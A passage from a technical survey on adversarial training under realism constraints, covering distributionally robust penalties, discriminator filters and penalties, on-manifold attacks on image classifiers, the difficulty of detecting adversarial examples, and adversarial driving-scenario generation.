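A hard rule has no weight to tune and works the same way at any scale of loss. But it needs a test with a definite answer, such as a solver's proof that a scheduling problem has no solution. No procedure can prove that a photograph looks real. A rule also blocks only what it describes. Volpi and colleagues' rule stops the adversary from changing the label 4 to a 9, but it doesn't stop it from closing the top of the 4 and keeping the label, which only the penalty on feature changes discourages.

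### Moving digits and street scenes

Searching over all possible distributions is intractable, but with a Wasserstein penalty, the adversary can find the best one by finding the best change to each real example separately. Volpi and colleagues use this result, so they only need a plain pixel search on each image.

The adversary's penalty depends on distance in the network's last hidden layer, so an image can change a great deal in its pixels, for example by gaining colour, without being penalised much. When the penalty's weight, β, is large, training against this adversary is roughly ordinary training plus a term that penalises how steeply the loss rises as the features change. That term is proportional to the squared gradient divided by β.

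Penalizing changes in these features limits how much loss the adversary can gain, but it does little to separate hard examples from invalid ones. The loss depends on the image only through that last layer, so the adversary cannot raise the loss without moving the features. A real but hard 7 that the network mistakes for a 1 has features far from those of an ordinary 7, and a 4 redrawn as a 9 has features far from those of an ordinary 4, so the penalty applies to both.

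Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested on four other collections. In each round, the search took 15 steps per image. Later rounds could start from copies made in earlier ones, so changes could accumulate. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Test digits | Ordinary training | β = 1, one round | β = 1, four rounds | Four rounds, range over 11 values of β |
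|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 30.4–34.6 |
| MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 56.7–60.1 |
| Computer-generated digits (SYN) | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 | 41.8–45.0 |
| Handwritten postal digits (USPS) | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 76.3–78.4 |

Accuracy rose on the three collections that look least like MNIST and fell on the postal digits, which look most like it. Volpi and colleagues say it fell because a worst-case search does not explore the area close to the training data.

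The last column shows that accuracy hardly changed across the 11 values of β, which run from one millionth to 10,000. This is surprising because, by the derivation above, the adversary should move far less at the top of that range than at the bottom. The team welcomes the result, because nobody can tune β for unseen conditions. But it also suggests that the fixed number and size of the search steps limited the adversary more than the penalty did. If so, the experiment is decent evidence for this kind of augmentation but weak evidence for the penalty.

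Another way to avoid the tuning problem is to train seven models with different weights and use the most confident one for each image. This was more accurate than using a single model, though again not on the postal digits.

On simulated street scenes, where the network labels every pixel, the gains were larger but less consistent. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100. When the training scenes were of motorways at night, the method raised the score from 10.9 to 22.0 on winter scenes from a city modelled on New York. It beat ordinary training in all 50 comparisons that used motorway scenes for training, but did worse in nine of ten test conditions when the training scenes came from that city in spring.

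### When reweighting changes nothing

Limits based on the ratio q/p face a more basic objection. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove that training against an adversary that can reweight each example separately can produce the same classifier as ordinary training.

The ratio cap shows why, if each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. The adversary puts as much weight as it can on the mistakes, so under a cap of c, a model with error rate e has a worst-case error of c × e, up to 100%. With a cap of 3, error rates of 10% and 20% become worst-case errors of 30% and 60%. The order never reverses, so the model with the lowest original error rate also has the lowest worst-case error. Hu and colleagues prove the same for the whole family of limits that includes the KL divergence.

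Networks train on a smooth loss instead of a count of mistakes. In the derivation above, the KL-penalised adversary's best reward is β log Z, where Z is the average of e^(L/β) over the real data, so training against this adversary is the same as ordinary training with the loss e^(L/β). If L is cross-entropy and P is the probability the model gives to the label, the new loss is P^(−1/β). With β = 0.5, it is 4 when P is 50% and 10,000 when P is 1%, compared with 0.69 and 4.61 for ordinary cross-entropy. An example that the model considers very unlikely, perhaps because its label is wrong, now counts 2,500 times as much as an uncertain one, instead of about 7 times.

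Hu and colleagues show that limits of this kind generally make the loss steeper, which makes training more sensitive to outliers. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the resulting classifier still makes the same decisions as an ordinary one. Linear classifiers trained against the free adversary had higher ordinary error than ordinary classifiers on all eight datasets tested. When the mix of classes shifted in the worst permitted way, they did better than ordinary classifiers on two datasets, worse on five and the same on one.

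Their remedy is to sort the training examples into groups and let the adversary choose only one weight per group. Suppose 90% of the data belong to a common group and 10% to a rare one. Model A has an error of 2% on the common group and 60% on the rare one, and model B has 9% on both. A is better on average, at 7.8% against 9%. An adversary that can multiply the weight of single examples by up to 5 raises the error to 39% for A and 45% for B, so training would still select A. Under the same limit, an adversary that must weight whole groups can raise the rare group to at most half of the data. A's error is then 31% and B's is still 9%, so training would select B.

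On the Adult census dataset, with classes as the groups, this lowered the error under the worst shift from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Free reweighting left the error under the worst shift at 30.4%. But someone must know in advance which groups matter to use the group-based method.

The proof does not cover adversaries that move examples. Two classifiers can make the same mistakes on the real data and still differ in how far an adversary must move an image before each one misclassifies it. A Wasserstein penalty is sensitive to that difference.

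### Adversaries that must generalise

Designers who don't know the groups can instead restrict the adversary by making it a neural network. A network tends to assign similar weights to similar examples, so it should pick out a whole neglected group more easily than scattered mislabelled examples.

Michel and colleagues (2021) use a small language model as the adversary, which assigns a probability to every pair of text and label. It could also write new examples, but the team feared that it would sometimes generate invalid ones and that the target model would learn from them. The target model therefore trains only on real examples, each weighted by q(x,y)/q₀(x,y), where q is the adversary's probability and q₀ is the probability from the same language model before adversarial training. The adversary also trains on the real examples, with weights proportional to e^(L/β), so it learns to imitate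 the ideal distribution q*.

The first test used an artificial task with two groups of points, one 50 times as common as the other. Ordinary training reached 84.7% accuracy on average and 49.8% on the worse group. Without a limit, the adversary diverged every time, and average accuracy fell to 50.0% with no improvement for the worse group. A KL limit raised the worse group's accuracy to 58.4%, but results varied widely between runs. Training the adversary to imitate q* raised it to 64.3% with much less variation.

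Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, simplify the system. The adversary no longer has to model language or images. It reads an example with its label and gives a single number f, and the weight of example i in a batch is

$$r_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

In a batch of four with f values of 0, 0, 0 and 2, the last example gets 71% of the weight. Dividing by the sum stops the adversary from raising the total loss by giving every example a high weight. A KL penalty keeps the weights from becoming too uneven, and both networks update at the same time.

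The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst group in four tests. In the film reviews, the team added the word "so" to 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones, so a classifier may learn to rely on that word. The tweets are labelled for abuse and grouped by that label and the writer's dialect. The bird photographs mostly show water birds against water and land birds against land, and the portraits contain very few blond men. Only the method in the last column was given each example's group during training.

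| Test | Ordinary training | Free KL reweighting | Language-model adversary (2021) | Learned weights (2022) | Groups known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2.2 | 28.1 | 35.0 | 50.7 | 67.7 |
| Tweets | 19.6 | 17.5 | 30.3 | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| Birds | 68.3 | 72.2 | – | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Portraits | 40.3 | 43.3 | – | 55.8 | 89.2 |

Free reweighting helped a lot on the film reviews, so in practice it does not always reduce to ordinary training. The learned weights did better in all four tests, though only slightly on the bird test. But they lowered average accuracy in three of them, for example from 95.1% to 86.6% on the film reviews.

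A test with random labels supports the explanation that a network is less able to single out bad examples. When the team randomized a tenth of the film-review labels, average accuracy fell by about 20 points with free reweighting and about 5 points with the learned weights.

But a large enough network could also learn to weight every example separately, and Hu and colleagues' objection would apply again. Michel and colleagues think simultaneous updates prevent this, because the adversary never reaches its optimum before the target model changes. On a small artificial task, giving the adversary extra updates between the target model's updates lowered accuracy on the worst group, and the drop was greater for larger adversaries. In the 2021 work, switching to a weaker language model, over four times worse at predicting the text, raised worst-group accuracy on the film reviews from 35.0% to 43.7%.

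The penalty coefficient β again mattered less than the adversary's speed. In the 2021 system, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 raised worst-group accuracy on held-out reviews only from 39.7% to 44.7%. Making the adversary learn ten times faster than at the best setting cut accuracy from 44.7% to 25.6%, and making it learn ten times slower cut it to 28.6%. With β = 0.01, an example whose loss is higher by 0.1 gets 22,000 times the weight in the adversary's training, so the penalty hardly limits the adversary. Much of the restraint seems to have come from the adversary being slow and imperfect.

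The team also used the KL divergence to decide when to stop training. They tested each saved model against all the saved adversaries except those whose divergence exceeded log 10, which is the divergence of an adversary that selects the worst tenth of the data. The limit matches the worst tenth only approximately, because an adversary with uneven weights can produce a higher average loss at the same divergence. In the bell-curve example, a KL limit of log 10 allows an average loss of 2.15, compared with 1.75 for the worst tenth. On the film reviews, choosing the model by average accuracy rather than by this test gave a worst-group accuracy of zero.

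### A discriminator as the penalty

KL penalties need probabilities and Wasserstein penalties need a distance, and both are hard to define well for photographs. A discriminator can instead learn the penalty from examples. In *Learning to Generate Synthetic Data via Compositing*, Tripathi, Chandra and colleagues (2019) train three networks together to improve a detector of people in photographs.

The adversary, which they call a synthesizer, receives a background photograph and a cut-out of a person. It chooses six numbers that determine how to rotate, stretch, skew and place the cut-out, and the system pastes it in. The target model then tries to find the person, while the discriminator tries to tell pasted images from real ones. The objective is

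$$\max_S\min_T\,L_T\;+\;\min_S\max_D\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log D\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{pasted}}\big[\log(1-D)\big]\Big)$$

where S is the synthesizer, T the target model and D the discriminator's score. For a single pasted image, the synthesizer's reward is therefore L_T − log(1 − D). An ideal discriminator gives a score of p/(p+q), which turns the second term into a bonus of log(1 + p/q) for realism.

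This bonus is a weak restraint. The table compares it with two other ways to use the same discriminator.

| Density ratio p/q | Bonus, −log(1 − D) | Penalty, −log D | Penalty, log((1 − D)/D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.62 | 4.61 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

Replacing an image with a ratio of 1 with a completely unrealistic one lowers the synthesizer's reward by at most 0.69, so the synthesizer still benefits if the detector's loss rises by more than that. The other two penalties keep growing as the image becomes less realistic. The last one equals log(q/p), and its average over the adversary's examples is the KL divergence, so a good discriminator can supply a KL penalty without explicit formulas for p or q.

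Pasting also leaves faint marks around the edge of the cut-out. The detector could learn that such an edge means a person, much as Kurakin and colleagues' network learned to read labels from noise, and the discriminator could learn that it means a fake and ignore everything else. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also cut person-shaped pieces out of other backgrounds and paste them in with the same blending. An edge may then surround either a person or a piece of background, so neither network can rely on it.

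They added the parts of the system one at a time and measured average precision in finding people. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box by at least 0.5 under the loose criterion, or 0.8 under the strict one. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by their combined area.

| System | Loose (0.5) | Strict (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector without pasted images | 78.93 | 29.54 |
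| Pasted images, basic version | 79.02 | 29.64 |
| Also removing faulty cut-outs | 79.13 | 30.72 |
| Also dropout in the synthesizer | 79.02 | 30.80 |
| Also pasting marks into backgrounds | 79.34 | 31.25 |
| Also equal numbers of real and pasted images | 79.61 | 31.96 |
| Also the discriminator | 79.53 | 32.22 |

The discriminator lowered the score by 0.08 at the loose criterion and raised it by 0.26 at the strict one. Its largest gain was 0.79, at an overlap of 0.7. The paper gives no spread between runs, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. Removing faulty cut-outs, which affected about a tenth of the images, added 1.08 at the strict criterion, four times the discriminator's gain. In a further experiment on kitchen products, the team left the discriminator out because it made no noticeable difference, and average precision still rose from 86.3 to 89.8.

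The small effect doesn't show that realism is unimportant. Two earlier methods of pasting, one random and one guided by context, made the person detector worse than no pasting at all. The synthesizer also had little room to go wrong, since it could only move real cut-outs around on real photographs. The bonus was weak too, which may be another reason for the small effect. Some of the team's own examples of pasted images that fooled the detector show people in unrealistic circumstances.

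A realism penalty can also be too easy to satisfy. Mounsaveng and colleagues use a discriminator to give their image generator the stronger −log D reward for staying within the right class. With this discriminator alone, accuracy on 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs rose only from 66.7% to 67.2%, probably because the generator could satisfy it by returning the original photograph. A second discriminator, which rewards the generator for changing the photograph, gave 67.1% alone, and the two together gave 73.8%. The team also suspects that realism matters mainly towards the end of training, which would favour a β that rises over time.

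### Filter or penalty

None of these papers compares a filter with a penalty on the same task, so the choice rests mostly on how the two work.

A filter wastes examples. In the bell-curve case with a threshold of 0.5, the adversary must produce about 6,300 examples for every 1,000 that pass. That is tolerable if examples are quick to generate, but a serious burden if each one needs a simulation. A penalised adversary learns to avoid the examples that a filter would discard. But a designer can change a filter's threshold in seconds and apply the new one to existing examples, while each new value of β requires retraining the adversary. A filter also works with any adversary, including one that cannot compute a gradient through the discriminator.

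The filter is also easier to keep stable because it adds nothing to the adversary's training. A penalty gives the adversary a second objective, and the balance between the two shifts as the target model's loss changes. If the discriminator supplies the penalty, the training of three networks must be coordinated. But if the adversary's outputs move far from the data, the filter can be left with no examples to accept, which a working penalty prevents.

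The greatest risk with a learned penalty is that the adversary learns to exploit the discriminator's mistakes. Suppose the discriminator gives a high score to one broken example in 1,000. As a filter, it would let through about ten of 10,000 broken examples. An adversary rewarded for high scores can learn what those ten have in common and produce only examples like them. Tripathi and colleagues counter this by retraining the discriminator on new pasted images in every cycle, which works only as long as the discriminator keeps up with the adversary.

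AdaSolver avoids most of the problem by using its discriminator only as a filter, so a high score doesn't directly increase the adversary's reward. A designer who wants a learned penalty could similarly train a second discriminator, leave it out of the reward, and use it to filter the results.

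## Image classifiers, where filtering can remove the examples that matter

An image classifier that must withstand deliberate attacks may benefit from training on examples far from the real data, because the examples that would correct its mistakes may be the ones a discriminator rejects. Filters and realism penalties are both based on the assumption that such examples are poor training data.

In an invented example, each image consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, lies between 0.5 and 1.5 for one class and between −1.5 and −0.5 for the other. The second, x₂, is a background pixel that is 0 in every real image. The classifier computes x₁ + 5x₂ and picks the class by the sign of the result. The 5 is the weight's initial value, which training left unchanged because x₂ was always 0.

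Suppose an adversary may change each number by up to 0.3, starting from an image with x₁ = 1. Changing only x₁ can lower the score to 0.7, and the classifier is still right. Lowering x₂ as well brings the score to 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, and the classifier is wrong. The classifier needs a weight below about 2.3 on x₂ to get this image right under every permitted change, and it can learn that only from images with a non-zero background. Such images have zero probability under the data distribution, so a perfect discriminator would reject them all.

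### Searching among plausible images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether real classifiers behave like this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They call the set of plausible images the data manifold, which in the two-number case is the part of the line x₂ = 0 where real images lie. For one test, they built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, using the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. After an ordinary pixel attack on one of these letters, the nearest plausible image was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. A well-trained classifier already has a low loss all along the manifold, so moving off it is the quickest way to raise the loss.

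To find adversarial images on the manifold, the team searched inside a generative model. An encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, ten of them for handwritten digits, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. The adversary changes the list instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}\; L\big(\theta,\,\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta),\,y\big)$$

ζ is the change and η, usually 0.3, is the most that any of the numbers may move. If the decoder produces only plausible images, all the adversary's images will be plausible. The adversary made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, but successful ones were much harder to find than successful pixel changes.

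Training on these images lowered the error on ordinary test images, especially when there were few real training images. The benefit was large for the letters, smaller for handwritten digits, and close to zero for pictures of clothing, which the generative model imitated less well. For digits and clothing, the team recovered the benefit with an adversary that could only shift, shear, scale and rotate the real images. Random changes of the same kinds helped less, and random changes to the list z did not help at all. The search for hard examples therefore mattered here, whereas in Mounsaveng and colleagues' experiment most of the gain came from variety.

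On-manifold training did not improve robustness to small pixel changes. The team tested this with an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack's success rate hardly depended on a network's accuracy on ordinary images. In simple fully connected networks, it stayed near 100% at every level of accuracy unless they had trained on pixel attacks. Networks trained on pixel attacks became more robust, but for the letters they needed 1.5 to 2 times as many real images to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Training on a mix of on-manifold and pixel attacks gave results in between, with better accuracy but less robustness than pixel attacks alone.

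An image can stay on the manifold and still end up with the wrong label. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class, so that a search starting from a 4 could produce only 4s. When they used one model for all classes, the search sometimes crossed into another class, even with η reduced to 0.1, and produced mislabeled images like the 4 that became a 9. Training with this single model gave slightly higher test error than ordinary training.

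Real data also have no sharp boundary between plausible and implausible images. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), adversarial examples are common in regions where training data are sparse, and attacks that start from real images in those regions still succeed after adversarial training. A filter that discards low-density images would remove more examples from these regions, where they would help the classifier most, than from others.

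### Versions with diffusion models

Stutz and colleagues expected on-manifold training to improve as generative models did. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) tried it with Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise and a written prompt into a picture. Their target was a classifier that tells AI-made pictures from real ones. They kept each prompt fixed and adjusted the starting noise until the classifier mistook the picture for a real photograph. This worked for all 1,000 prompts, often within about ten steps.

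The team added 6,000 of these pictures to the training data, and the classifier became significantly better at recognising pictures from unfamiliar generators. This agrees with the earlier finding that on-manifold training helps a classifier generalise. The task suits the method unusually well because every picture from the generator is AI-made, so the label stays correct however far the search goes.

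The same experiment suggests that an adversary could fool a discriminator filter, since the target model was a discriminator between real and generated images. At first it correctly classified the generator's ordinary output for every prompt. Zhou and colleagues attribute its later failures to reliance on patterns left by the starting noise. A filter with this weakness would pass an adversary's images once the adversary could search for ones it misclassifies.

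Most current work on robustness uses diffusion models differently, to supply realistic images that an adversary then moves off the manifold. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the leading method, which adds millions of generated images to the real ones and then attacks all of them in pixel space. Huang and colleagues also tested a simple classifier built on a diffusion model's internal features, without adversarial training. It withstood very small changes better than an ordinary network, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches inside a pretrained diffusion autoencoder for adversarial images but does not train on them.

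### An objective with a filter inside

The 99.4% rejection rate reported earlier comes from *Reducing Accuracy Gap in Adversarial Training by Discriminating Adversarial Samples*, which began as an attempt to filter training images. Qiuling Xu, then a doctoral student at Purdue University, wrote it with four colleagues. The PDF has the copyright line of the artificial-intelligence conference AAAI, but Xu's (2022) CV lists the work only as a preprint.

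Xu and colleagues wanted adversarial examples that a classifier gets wrong but that still look like real data. Write q_θ for the adversary's distribution, which depends on the classifier's parameters θ because the adversary attacks that classifier. Their objective is then

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[x\in S]\big]+2\,\mathrm{JS}(q_\theta,p),\qquad S=\Big\{x:\tfrac{p(x)}{q_\theta(x)}\ge c\Big\}$$

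The first term is the loss on adversarial examples whose density ratio is at least c; all other examples contribute zero. The second term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is meant to keep the adversary's distribution close to the data. It is related to the KL divergence and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2 (about 0.69) for distributions that do not overlap. A discriminator trained with cross-entropy can provide the density ratio, as derived earlier.

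The team gave up on this objective for two reasons. First, they expected the filter to remove too many of the examples that change the classifier's decisions, so the classifier would keep its clean accuracy but gain little robustness. The rejection rate supports this, since the finished discriminator would have passed only about 60 of 10,000 images from the PGD attack. Second, they expected the classifier and discriminator to oscillate instead of settling, because each one's training examples depend on the other.

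They did not test the first reason directly. They cite their experiments as evidence that filtering training images fails, but they did not train a classifier on filtered images in any of them.

### The surrogate game

Xu and colleagues split the problem so that they can train the classifier and the discriminator separately. They train the classifier on all the adversarial images, as in ordinary adversarial training. They train the discriminator in what they call a surrogate game against its own adversary, which alters real images to make the discriminator accept them as natural, without using the classifier.

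One step in their justification mistakenly treats the discriminator's lowest possible loss as equal to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the loss falls as the divergence rises. If the two distributions are identical, the divergence is 0, and the discriminator can only guess, so its total loss is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. If they do not overlap, twice the divergence is 1.39 and the loss is 0. The final result, that the two separate losses together are at least as large as the original objective, still holds, but only because an unrestricted adversary can return the original image unchanged, which forces the discriminator's loss up to at least 1.39. The discriminator can then do no better than answer 50% for every image, so it learns nothing from winning this version of the game.

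Because an adversary that can return the original image makes the game too hard, Xu and colleagues made the difficulty adjustable. They replace a randomly chosen fraction δ of the numbers in an image with slightly noisy values that the adversary cannot change. At δ = 1 the discriminator only has to recognise random noise, while at δ = 0 the adversary is unrestricted. Training starts with δ at 1 and lowers it over the first 25 of 140 epochs. For CIFAR-10 they stopped at 0.01, which leaves about 31 of an image's 3,072 numbers with noise that the adversary cannot remove.

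The gradual increase in difficulty matters because a discriminator that starts with the hard game may learn nothing. However, a real attacker does not have to leave any noise in place, so a discriminator that succeeds in the game may still fail against an attack. The theoretical bound does not cover this easier game either, so the case for the discriminator depends on experiments.

### Filtering at the time of use

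After training, the discriminator screens the images that the classifier receives, and the system rejects any that look unnatural. The team set the threshold to reject 1% of real training images, and it rejected 1.7% of real test images.

The table gives the percent accuracy of two classifiers on CIFAR-10. A rejected clean image counts as an error. An attack succeeds only if the altered image passes the discriminator and the classifier then mislabels it. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any attack the team tried, including attacks designed with full knowledge of the filter.

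| Classifier | Clean, no filter | Clean, with filter | Attacked, no filter | Attacked, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 42.9 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 85.8 | 44.1 | 77.6 |

For the adversarially trained classifier, the 44.1% comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The filter reduces the gap between clean and attacked accuracy from about 43 points to 8 by raising attacked accuracy, while clean accuracy falls slightly. The team leaves the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training for future work. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, the filter raises the worst attacked accuracy from 17.2% to 40.2%.

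The two rows of the table also suggest how filtering would affect training data. With the filter on, both classifiers face only attacks that pass it, yet the adversarially trained one does 35 points better. That classifier was trained on the kind of images the discriminator would almost always reject. Training on them evidently helped it classify images the discriminator accepts too, so discarding them before training would probably have removed much of the 35-point advantage.

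Xu and colleagues ran the same tests on two older detectors, each paired with the adversarially trained classifier. The first estimates how densely real data surround an image in the classifier's feature space. Its worst-case accuracy was 45.6%, hardly better than with no filter. The second, *GAT*, trains a separate detector for each class and reached 49.6%, though its designers had presented it as robust to attackers who know about it. The team set both thresholds to keep clean accuracy near 86%, which is more lenient than the original papers intended. At their usual settings, the detectors might have caught more attacks but also rejected more real images.

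### The record of earlier detectors

The 77.6% calls for caution, because many detectors have looked strong until someone attacked them properly. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (2017), Gong, Wang and Ku built a classifier that separated adversarial images from clean ones with over 99% accuracy and, they reported, withstood a second round of attack. A month later, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that the properties these methods relied on are not intrinsic to adversarial images. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

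An attacker can also aim for a normal density ratio. Gondara's estimates of that ratio separated real digits from strongly altered ones. Gondara then weakened the attack until altered images had almost the same estimated ratio as real ones, and it still fooled the classifier nearly as well. A normal ratio therefore does not make an image harmless, but the estimates compare whole samples of images, so this does not show that every altered image would pass a filter.

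Xu and colleagues tried four ways of attacking the classifier and discriminator together, varied the settings, and ran the most effective attack for 1,000 steps. Their discriminator still rejected about 80% of the images from that attack. It also rejected 82% of the images from an attack that uses no gradients and was unlike any it was trained on. But defenders who design their own attacks may miss the one that works, which would make their defence look stronger than it is.

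*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test of an attack's strength. The evaluator alters the defended model so that adversarial examples are guaranteed to exist within the permitted changes, then checks whether the attack finds them. If it usually fails, its failure against the original model is only weak evidence that the model is robust. Passing the test does not prove that an attack is strong enough, but the 77.6% figure is reported without even this check.

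### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector able to withstand all changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands all changes up to ε/2. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector can reject a suspicious image without working out what it shows.

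Suppose the detector is reliable up to a distance of 8. This means that it accepts the original image and labels it correctly, and that it either correctly labels or rejects every altered image within 8 of the original. An attacker moves the original by 4. If the detector accepts the altered image, its label is right. If it rejects the image, the new classifier searches within 4 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is 4 away. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the detector labels it correctly.

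Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because an exhaustive search around an image would take far too long. But it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than computing power does, so a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built one. The proof also works in the opposite direction, from classifiers to detectors. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the pattern closely, since a classifier reaches 39% accuracy against perturbations of 4/255 and a detector reaches 37% at 8/255.

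Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best known, in most cases by a wide margin. One detector's 75% accuracy implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known had reached 30%. Another detector, for handwritten digits, supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. Changes that large would often let an attacker replace a 4 with a real 9. Both of the older detectors that Xu and colleagues tested are among the 12.

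The accuracy-gap result does better on this test. Accuracy of 77.6% against changes of up to 8/255 implies that a classifier exists with 77.6% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. The best classifier trained without outside data had reached about 79% at that size in 2021, so the claim is plausible, though it would mean that a fairly simple discriminator had brought an ordinary robust classifier almost level with the best. The filtered accuracy of 85.1% under AutoAttack would fail the same test if read as a worst case. Only the 77.6% figure is worth quoting, because AutoAttack did not take the filter into account.

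Other defences applied at inference also have a poor record. Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, excludes defences that depend on randomness or repeated optimisation at inference, because adaptive attacks often break them. A fixed discriminator uses neither, but the competitive models in the ranking still relied on adversarial training in early 2026.

### Clean accuracy or worst-case robustness

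A filter on training data can help with clean accuracy by keeping difficult images that resemble real ones and removing those that would distort what the classifier learns about ordinary pictures. Searching on the manifold can do the same with less waste, provided that the generative model is good and the labels stay correct. But a filter may not address the cause of the lost accuracy. Rade and Moosavi, in *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, attribute the loss to adversarial training moving the boundary between classes unnecessarily far from the data in some directions. If they are right, a weaker attack, as in friendly adversarial training, may help more than a filter. Separate batch normalisation is another alternative.

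Filtering the training data probably makes a classifier less robust to worst-case small pixel changes. An attacker can use images off the data manifold, and a classifier that has never trained on such images behaves on them much like the two-number classifier with its arbitrary weight of 5. None of these papers reports the direct test, which is to train the same classifier with and without the filter and attack both versions. Until someone runs that test, a designer who needs this kind of robustness should keep unrealistic examples in training, as long as their labels are correct, and use a discriminator only to screen inputs after training.

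## Driving scenarios and simulated environments

In simulated driving, the target model is a driving policy, a network that turns a car's sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. The adversary controls other road users. The simulator detects collisions and measures progress, so wrong labels are not a concern. But the adversary can cause collisions very easily. If it swerves a car across three lanes into the policy's car, the two will collide however well the policy drives, and the policy may learn as little from the crash as a classifier learns from an unrecognisable image.

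*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems. An adversary that maximises loss may exploit a loophole in the simulator or keep repeating a few kinds of attack. While the policy is still weak, almost every scenario makes it fail, so failure gives the adversary little guidance. Two collisions with the same loss can also have different causes, such as seeing a car too late or seeing it and not braking. SPHINX therefore analyses the policy's internal features and uncertainty before a language model plans the next scenarios.

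### How SAGE generates a dangerous driver

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, built a generator called SAGE. It starts from nine-second recordings of real traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, replays them in a simulator, and gives one of the other vehicles a new path. A network already trained to predict how recorded vehicles move proposes 32 paths, and fine-tuning teaches it to propose more dangerous ones. The adversarial reward for a path is

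$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}10\,(1-t/T) & \text{if the vehicles collide at time } t\\ e^{-0.2\,d} & \text{if they do not}\end{cases}$$

where T is the length of the scenario and d is the smallest distance in metres between the centres of the two vehicles. A collision a quarter of the way through scores 7.5, and a pass at 5 metres scores 0.37. The second line gives the network something to improve on before it has caused any collisions. The first line pays more for early collisions, which are harder to avoid, and nothing in the reward checks whether a good driver could have avoided them.

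The realism penalty has a kinematic part and a behavioural part. The kinematic part penalises forward acceleration or braking above 7 m/s², sideways acceleration above 6 m/s², and turning faster than 0.8 radians (46 degrees) per second. The behavioural part penalises turning through more than half a circle in total, and spinning while almost stationary. Most of the terms have the form log(1 + e^(|x| − limit)), which is small well below the limit and grows steadily above it.

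Nie and colleagues set these limits by hand, so the penalty does not measure distance from real driving. A car that steers smoothly into its neighbour receives almost no penalty, although hardly anyone drives like that. The paths stay close to recorded traffic because the fine-tuning loss discourages large departures from the pretrained network, much as a KL penalty would.

### Map rules as a precondition

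A path must also stay on the road and avoid other vehicles. A weighted penalty would not guarantee this, because a large enough adversarial reward could outweigh it.

SAGE instead learns from pairs of paths. A path that obeys the map rules always beats one that breaks them, whatever their rewards. Between two legal paths, the winner is the one with the higher value of w_adv R_adv − w_real P_real, where P_real is the realism penalty and the two weights set the trade-off. SAGE ignores pairs that differ by 0.2 or less. For a winning path a and a losing path b, training minimises

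$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right]\right)$$

π is the probability under the network being fine-tuned, π_ref is the probability under the pretrained one, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. With β at 0.05, making the winner 100 times likelier relative to the loser than it was at the start only lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.58.

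This precondition is similar to AdaSolver's infinite penalty for problems with no solution, except that it only shapes training and does not block illegal paths afterwards. Nearly 90% of the generated paths obeyed the map rules. The average penalty for crossing lines was 11.65 without the rules, 1.49 with a weighted penalty and 1.08 with the precondition, so most of the benefit came from including the rules at all. The weighted version caused slightly more collisions, 78.1% against 76.2%.

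### Blending two experts

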